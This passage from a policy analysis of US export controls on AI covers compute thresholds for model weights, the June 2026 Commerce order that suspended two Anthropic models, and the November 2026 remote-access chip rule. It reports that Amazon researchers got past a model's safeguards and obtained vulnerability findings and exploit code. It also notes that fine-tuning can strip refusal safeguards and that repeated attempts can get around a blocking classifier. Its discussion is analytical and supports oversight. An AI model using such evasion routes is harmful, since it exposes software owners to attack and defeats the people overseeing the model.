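BIS could have lowered the threshold each year to keep up. But each reduction would have extended the rule to more companies and more foreign models, and BIS had already argued that controlling widely available models was pointless.

A defender of the rule can reply that BIS wanted to slow the spread of the newest models, not to hold back a fixed capability permanently. The delay would give officials time to understand each generation before its weights went abroad. BIS set some of its chip allowances to keep foreign clusters about 12 months behind the frontier. Leading developers spend more on compute as their methods improve, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would have kept covering their newest models for years. This reply is convincing if the danger depends on who is first, as it might in a military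 competition. It is much weaker for BIS's other main example, a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon, because such a model remains just as dangerous after a better one comes out.

### What the count misses

Training compute measures the computation a developer did before releasing a model. Since late 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model, developers have also improved results by having models reason at run time, writing out long intermediate steps before answering. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer and about 8 × 10^16 if it first works through 100,000 tokens. The second answer may be far better, even though the model's weights and training compute are the same.

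Anyone who holds the weights can choose how much computing power the model uses to work out an answer. They can also run the model many times and keep the best attempt, which works especially well when success is easy to check, as with code meant to break into a computer. With enough computing power, a model below the threshold may do better on such a task than a model above it that answers straight away.

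Teaching a model to reason makes the count of computing used in training less certain. Developers have the model attempt a problem many times and then reinforce the attempts that worked. The model generates a lot of text that they never train on, so an estimate based on training tokens leaves out much of the computing they used.

BIS did count fine-tuning, but fine-tuning takes very few operations. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations, one forty-thousandth of its original training. That could be enough to give it specialist knowledge, or to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. BIS cited the ease of removing safeguards as a reason to control weights, but safeguards are also easy to remove from models below the threshold, whose weights companies could export freely.

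Specialised models may need much less compute to train. BIS described the risk that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help people without expertise make weapons. Executive Order 14110 had set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. BIS did not include a lower threshold for such models in 4E091.

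### Objections and withdrawal

Most of the public argument was about chips. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, several prominent US technology companies complained that the rule would hold back American business without addressing the security concerns, although some AI companies supported it. The controls on weights mainly burdened developers that wanted to place copies of their models with foreign partners or in customers' own data centres. A developer that sold its model only through an API had little reason to object to them.

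Allies objected to the ranking of countries. The favoured list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, and the European Commission protested as soon as the rule came out. Governments in the middle group could reasonably ask why Washington trusted their neighbours more, particularly when it also claimed authority over models that their companies had trained.

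The Trump administration gave similar reasons for dropping the rule. The Commerce Department said that it "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds that BIS was worried about diplomatic tension with countries given "second-tier" status. These objections concern worldwide licensing and do not address whether 10^26 was the right threshold or whether model weights need some kind of control.

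The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore it until the department had formally revoked it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A company that sent controlled weights abroad during that time was relying only on an instruction to staff, because the law had not changed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that a rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the whole Diffusion Rule, including the part on weights.

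In May 2025 BIS also issued guidance on training models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Mondaq's summary, suppliers of advanced chips or computing services should treat such training as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A foreign company that trained a model which could support those uses risked being added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. The guidance set no minimum number of operations, so it had no threshold to go out of date, but each supplier had to judge what a customer's model might eventually be used for.

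## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

BIS's entry for model weights left customers free to use the models through an API. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted that use by sending a letter to one company. For 18 days the department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, although no customer would have received the weights.

### From release to return

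Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. More precisely, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving them access. He threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.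 Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US billing address does not reveal citizenship, and many people reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a business that had built Fable 5 into its internal tools might have had to find out which of its employees were foreign nationals.

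On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

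Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards and officials feared that someone would get past the ones on Fable 5. The annex gave officials a list of named recipients for Mythos 5, which is how export licensing normally works, while Fable 5, the public version, had no such list.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals out. Officials had used a law about who may receive an item to get the model fixed, since the main change Anthropic announced was a better filter for dangerous requests, which applied to Americans and foreigners alike.

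### Two provisions and three new steps

Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June, revealing its legal basis. Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. He also relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers is-informed letters about military-intelligence users. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, considered this letter new in three ways: Commerce treated a model as a controlled item, treated access to it as an export, and applied the requirement to foreign persons everywhere.

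Commerce's first difficulty with the model itself is the definition of "technology", because Lutnick did not identify any other item whose development, production or use would require these models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought that the weights fit the definition best. But a control on the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, since customers never receive the weights. He added that such a control might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

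Whether access to a model is an export depends largely on the meaning of "release" in the deemed-export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither technology nor source code, because the user sees only the reply and not the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Its three advisory opinions on cloud services support the same conclusion.

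Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back, laboriously, from object code to source code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with a model a release.

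Rozenshtein offered Commerce a better argument. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as the instructions needed to operate a listed hacking tool, and sending such an answer to a user in another country would plainly be an export. This theory fits the government's worry well, but it covers only the dangerous answers. To justify cutting off a Canadian who wanted help with a spreadsheet, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power.

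The worldwide scope is the hardest part to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people in allied countries. A defender could fairly say that a restriction limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to register from Beijing under his own name. But if the risk of evasion is enough to justify a worldwide requirement, the regulation's list of countries no longer limits anything.

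On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding and who would decide when to restore access.

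Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official answer at a House hearing in July. His position was that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process that BIS uses for licences (S&P Global, 2026). Even if he was right, the members had asked about section 4817, a separate ground with its own procedure. Commerce had a weak point on either ground. Section 744.22 allows a quick private letter but covers only certain countries and users. Section 4817 has no such list of countries, but the members read it as requiring notice.

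### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion, a small company in San Jose that makes software for drafting court documents, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because the company could not regain ground lost to competitors while the model was off.

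Legion asked the court to cancel the order. It said that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, and that the model and its answers were arguably "informational materials". Congress has barred the President from restricting such materials under the emergency powers used for most US sanctions. Lutnick had not relied on those powers, so the second argument was probably weaker.

The case never reached a ruling. Legion voluntarily dropped it within days of the government lifting the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic had a more direct grievance but chose to negotiate. Bove suggests it did so partly because it relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, and an open fight with the administration could have hurt both.

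A later challenger would face the same timing problem, since Commerce can withdraw a letter before a judge decides whether it was lawful. The 2018 Act also exempts most BIS actions under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. A company would have to show that officials went beyond the Act or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they gave poor reasons. A company can appeal within BIS, but the appeal goes to the under secretary, whose superior had signed the letter in this case.

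### What the Amazon researchers found

Officials acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers found a way past the safeguards and that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The disagreement was over how much this would help an attacker.

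David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the result gave a user the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and resorted to export controls only when it refused. Bove cites a *Politico* report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

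Anthropic called the findings minor. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were simple and already known. This conflicts with the press reports of previously unknown flaws. The difference matters because software owners may already have fixed a known flaw.

By 30 June the company had run comparisons, and it said that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. If this is correct, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could get equivalent help from a Chinese supplier.

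These claims come from a company defending its product. Its post does not give the prompts or the number of attempts, and a flaw is easier to reproduce when the tester already knows where it is. The comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. An attacker with the same technique and more patience might have got more out of Fable 5 than out of a weaker model. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but outsiders can't check this without the report. Officials defended their decision without publishing that report or an evaluation of their own.

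Outside opinion was mixed and not very well informed. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 professionals in cybersecurity and other technical fields signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk. On the other side, News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) repeats a report that, days before the order, a tester at the British government's AI institute described "substantial progress" towards a general way around Fable 5's safeguards. That would have been more serious than the Amazon finding. But the article is unreliable on other points, dating Fable 5's return to service at least a week too early, and Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found such a method.

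The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to explain why the Commerce Department had ordered the models off the market.

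The 99% figure applies to one technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic responds that the few responses that get through lack the detail to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also give Anthropic more chances to detect the user through monitoring. The classifier also wrongly blocks more requests from programmers who are only writing or debugging code.

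### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in the "safety margin" of its classifiers, the probably harmless requests that they block as a precaution, and so considered it minor. The classifiers also block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, because both attackers and defenders look for vulnerabilities. A jailbreak may unlock only something in the safety margin, or it may unlock a particular harmful behaviour. In the worst case, which Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic expects that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so it thinks it is more useful to ask how bad a given one is.

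The AI industry had no agreed way to answer that question. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting one, and its initial proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
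- Ease of weaponisation: how much human skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. One that works on the first prompt scores high.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could obtain the technique. One that is already circulating online scores high.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain, because weaker models did the same things, and low on breadth, because the technique exposed only one borderline behaviour. Sacks's "cyber weapon" would presumably score high on capability gain. The two sides disagreed about the facts that determine these scores, so a shared scale would not have settled the dispute, but they could have used it to identify which facts to establish. They could then have given the same tasks to Fable 5 and several weaker models, under conditions both had accepted, and compared the results before anyone switched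 off a model.

Anthropic did not explain how to combine the four scores, or what total should lead a government to act. A technique that could disable a power grid would be an emergency even if only three people knew about it and it scored low on discoverability. Capability gain is also measured relative to freely available models, so as those models improve, the same jailbreak will get a lower score even though it does as much damage as before. BIS had reasoned similarly when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Comparing against available models makes sense for deciding whether a restriction would achieve anything, but a low score does not mean that the world is safe from the attack.

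Without any scale, Lutnick could not cite a published threshold, and Anthropic could not show that it had stayed below one. The company warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. That is probably an exaggeration, since officials were unlikely to treat every developer this way, but they had not explained what made this case different.

### Speed, leverage and missing rules

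The main argument for the letter is that it was faster than a rule. Fable 5 had been public for three days when officials intervened, and drafting a rule would have taken months, in which an attacker could do a great deal with a model that finds flaws in other people's software. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out this view, which holds that it is sensible for officials to stop the possible export first and argue about the technical merits later.

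The letter also gave the government leverage. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier and promised officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Some of this extended work the company was already doing voluntarily, but it probably would not have moved so fast if its best product had not been switched off.

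The order mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Security teams using Mythos 5 to repair software lost it for two weeks, although the Amazon finding had not concerned that version. Foreign businesses learned that they could lose an American model in an evening, which gives them a reason to keep a Chinese or open-weight alternative ready. The nationality test also did not match the danger. Read literally, the letter would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but not a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who was trying to fix the safeguards.

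Better information about the model would have avoided some of this. The rest follows from using a letter that sets no published standard and gives the company no hearing beforehand. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts.

The lack of criteria also made it impossible to rule out a grudge as the motive. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military use of its models, and the defense secretary publicly welcomed the June order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that a federal judge in California had found the designation unlawful. A month later, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security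 Risk Suit Against DOD*. None of this proves that Commerce acted in bad faith, but it could have answered the suspicion easily if it had published a standard and applied it to OpenAI's models too.

The order may discourage outside testing in the longer term. Officials learned of the problem because outside researchers looked for it and documented it. A developer that expects such a report to lead to a shutdown has less reason to invite researchers in, unless it knows in advance which findings will lead to one.

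### Testing before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a more orderly process. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".

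A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days and that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners. Participation is voluntary, and Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models.

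Anthropic's models went through testing before their release. The company says that the US government, its British counterpart and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The Amazon researchers still found a problem, which is roughly what one should expect when millions of people can try a model that a limited number of testers have examined. Pre-release testing therefore needs to be paired with a rule for handling problems found after release, and the executive order doesn't include one.

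OpenAI's next release shows how the voluntary process worked. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, the company previewed GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release, and Axios reports that it complained that such reviews were not sustainable. No letter or licence was involved, but the request carried more weight because OpenAI had just seen its closest rival lose two models overnight.

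When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order. This makes the framework considerably less voluntary than its text suggests, and it means that a company's willingness to submit to testing depends on a legal power that no court has examined.

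The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) found that it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. It still had not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train models to pass them and attackers could learn what to look for. It is harder to see why officials need to hide the procedure, such as how long a review takes or how a company can contest a result.

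The quality of the decisions also depends on who does the testing. Kessler told Congress that BIS relies on CAISI to assess models, so the officials who send the letters rely on others to understand the systems. This division of labour is sensible if the testers are well staffed and independent, but by November 2026 there was reason to doubt that they were. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, reports that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

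The centre has kept working under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre drew up with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The practices are for developers who lose control of their AI agents during training or testing. They include reporting an incident to the government, but they don't cover what the government may then order a developer to do.

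## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Five months after the order against Anthropic, the government restricted another kind of remote use by limiting Chinese companies' rental of advanced US chips that they could not lawfully buy. Until then, an engineer in Hangzhou could log in to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on several thousand Nvidia chips and download the finished weights. No chip entered China, and the owner of the data centre did not seem to need a licence. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest (National Law Review, 2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but a company had less reason to pay a smuggler while it could apparently rent the same computing power legally.

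BIS released its remote-access rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. According to Moroses's *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (2026), Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports that advanced chips had been entering China. The Chinese government objected that the rule went against the consensus between the two countries' leaders. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

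The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. (Because of an executive order, these documents use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence.") Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

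### How the new control works

The new section of the EAR, 744.24, applies to advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, wherever they are going. It would cover a Taiwanese company's sale of servers containing 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data centre in Osaka. Building the chips into a foreign product does not exempt the sale, because BIS has ruled out the usual allowance for small amounts of US content.

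The seller must ask who will use the computing power. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The restriction therefore covers the Osaka branch of a Chinese retailer but not the Shanghai office of a Japanese carmaker.

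On WilmerHale's reading, BIS adds up the chip access that all the restricted customers at a data centre receive. Ten Chinese companies using 80 H100s each would together exceed the limit. BIS also counts "linked data centres" together, even if the link is only digital, so dividing the chips between Osaka and Tokyo would not keep the companies under the limit if the operator runs the two sites as one pool.

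The control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to a BIS explanation quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a Singaporean start-up rented 1,000 of the Osaka chips to build a model for a bank in Shanghai, the seller could need a licence for the chips. The same rule that abolished ECCN 4E091 thus gave BIS some influence over who receives models.

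The EAR's usual standard of "knowledge" applies, but BIS now expects the seller to investigate even when nothing looks suspicious. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

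The obligations continue after delivery. If the Osaka operator serves Japanese hospitals for a year and then rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese games company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. The operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. According to another National Law Review (2026) article, a seller that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

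Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. A pending application is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

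BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that decides which products a shopping site shows first. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. A system that also writes product descriptions does not qualify, because it generates new content. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, and an operator that doesn't inspect its customers' programs would struggle to notice when a customer switched from one to the other.

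The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips in Texas have not been exported, so under this rule a Chinese company can rent chips there that it could not rent in Osaka. American investigators can visit a data centre in Texas much more easily than one in Osaka, but the rule does not require its operator to find out who the customers are.

### What 12 million TPP buys

BIS calculates the TPP of a chip from its maximum speed:

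TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, or 15,832 without the rounding. With 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP stays the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting a faster speed for less precise arithmetic.

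It takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of the newer B200s, or 223 B300s. Four of the large racks in which Nvidia sells the B300 are enough.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because it is less than half the 2025 rule's yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP. But the earlier allowance renewed every year, so a buyer could have accumulated chips, whereas the new limit applies to the total that a data centre provides to restricted customers at any one time.

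The limit of 757 H100s is far below the size of a frontier training cluster. When xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, it had about 100,000 H100s, some 130 times the limit, and companies have since built much larger clusters. At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, 757 of them would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

But a company can do a lot without matching the frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with similar computing speed but slower connections between chips. A cluster of 757 chips could do that in about five months. After two years of threefold algorithmic progress a year, it would need only about 17 days. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, which would add considerably to the time.

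A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. If the operators had no other restricted customers, none would exceed the limit. The company could not easily combine the chips to train one large model, but it could use them to run finished models or to generate the practice attempts that developers use to teach a model to reason. If it coordinated the work closely across the ten sites, BIS might argue that the sites were linked.

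### Named countries and foreign factories

BIS also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use, because it thinks the risk of diversion there is unacceptably high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports of the parties, products and quantities, but they must still obey the limit on serving Chinese customers. BIS threatened import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

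The November rule probably just carried over the United Arab Emirates' existing licence requirement and its exceptions. Holland & Knight lists the Emirates as a sixth country with a new requirement, but BIS names only five in its summary. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that in July BIS moved the country to a more favoured group but kept the requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for approved recipients. These include government agencies, American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and, for 270 days, the Emirati AI company G42.

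Advisers also disagree about the deadline for public comments. BIS allowed 60 days from publication, which ends on 18 January 2027, the date given in Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster gives 19 January, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday. Under either deadline, companies had to start complying two months before the comment period ended.

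BIS tightened the rules on chip factories as well. In 2024, researchers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a part made by Taiwan's TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. Factories now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a Chinese designer doesn't need a licence. The rules can also hurt designers from friendly countries. Israeli companies cannot use one of the two routes to acceptance, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

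### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's legal authority is strongest when somebody sells a chip, because the seller is plainly supplying a physical item. In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export, but requiring a licence for the chips does not contradict that advice.

The obligations on operators are harder to justify. BIS relies on the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. But an operator that takes on a Chinese customer still owns its chips and uses them to rent out computing power. WilmerHale observes that if BIS intends to require licenses for the provision of computing capacity itself, it is making a significant exception to its own widely cited advice.

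A data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not exported anything or changed how it uses the chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift for such a data centre. The sanction for not complying is "future export restrictions", so operators that want to buy more American chips have a strong reason to comply even if a court would not enforce the demand.

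Congress could have settled the question by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale says BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. That support makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already has the power, although an agency may also ask Congress to clarify a power it believes it has.

BIS also claimed that rules in force since 2023 already prohibited some rentals. Those rules required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to BIS, that phrase had always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's total computing power.

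This older control covers different cases from the new one. If a Chinese company uses 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre, it is far below 12 million TPP but has 75% of the computing power, so the older control applies on BIS's reading. If it uses 1,000 of 5,000 H100s, it has 20% of the computing power and only the new control applies.

Some evidence supports BIS's view of the past. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reported that BIS had seen Chinese organisations using third countries to "divert or access restricted items". But Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) described similar wording, in a related part of the same package, as a way to stop companies getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. That concerns who receives the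 hardware, and a subsidiary that buys chips is quite different from an unrelated company that rents them out.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS advised companies that had broken the 2023 rule, under the agency's current interpretation, to report themselves. A data centre that does so may be treated more leniently, but it would be confessing to conduct that its lawyers may well have said was legal.

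### The H200 exception

Ten months before it restricted rentals, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell some advanced chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory, qualified, as did AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919. The B200 did not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

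An exporter has to show that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter also has to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS was already controlling remote use in January, but as a condition of a licence a company had chosen to seek.

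If Nvidia had sold 100,000 H200s in the United States, it could have applied to sell up to 50,000 in China. Those 50,000 chips would provide about 66 times the computing power at which BIS starts to require a licence for rentals. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying chips outside China. As a result, a company's Shanghai headquarters could have a better chance of getting H200s than its Paris subsidiary.

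If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, it is hard to see why chips in Shanghai should face easier rules than chips accessed remotely. One defence of the combination is that direct sales let BIS count the chips, set conditions and hold back the newest products. But BIS can do much of this with a licensed data centre in an allied country, where the chips may also be easier to inspect.

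### Smuggling and enforcement

Court cases give some idea of how chips are smuggled and in what quantities. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, to China through third countries. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. A month later, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that the smugglers had exported or tried to export.

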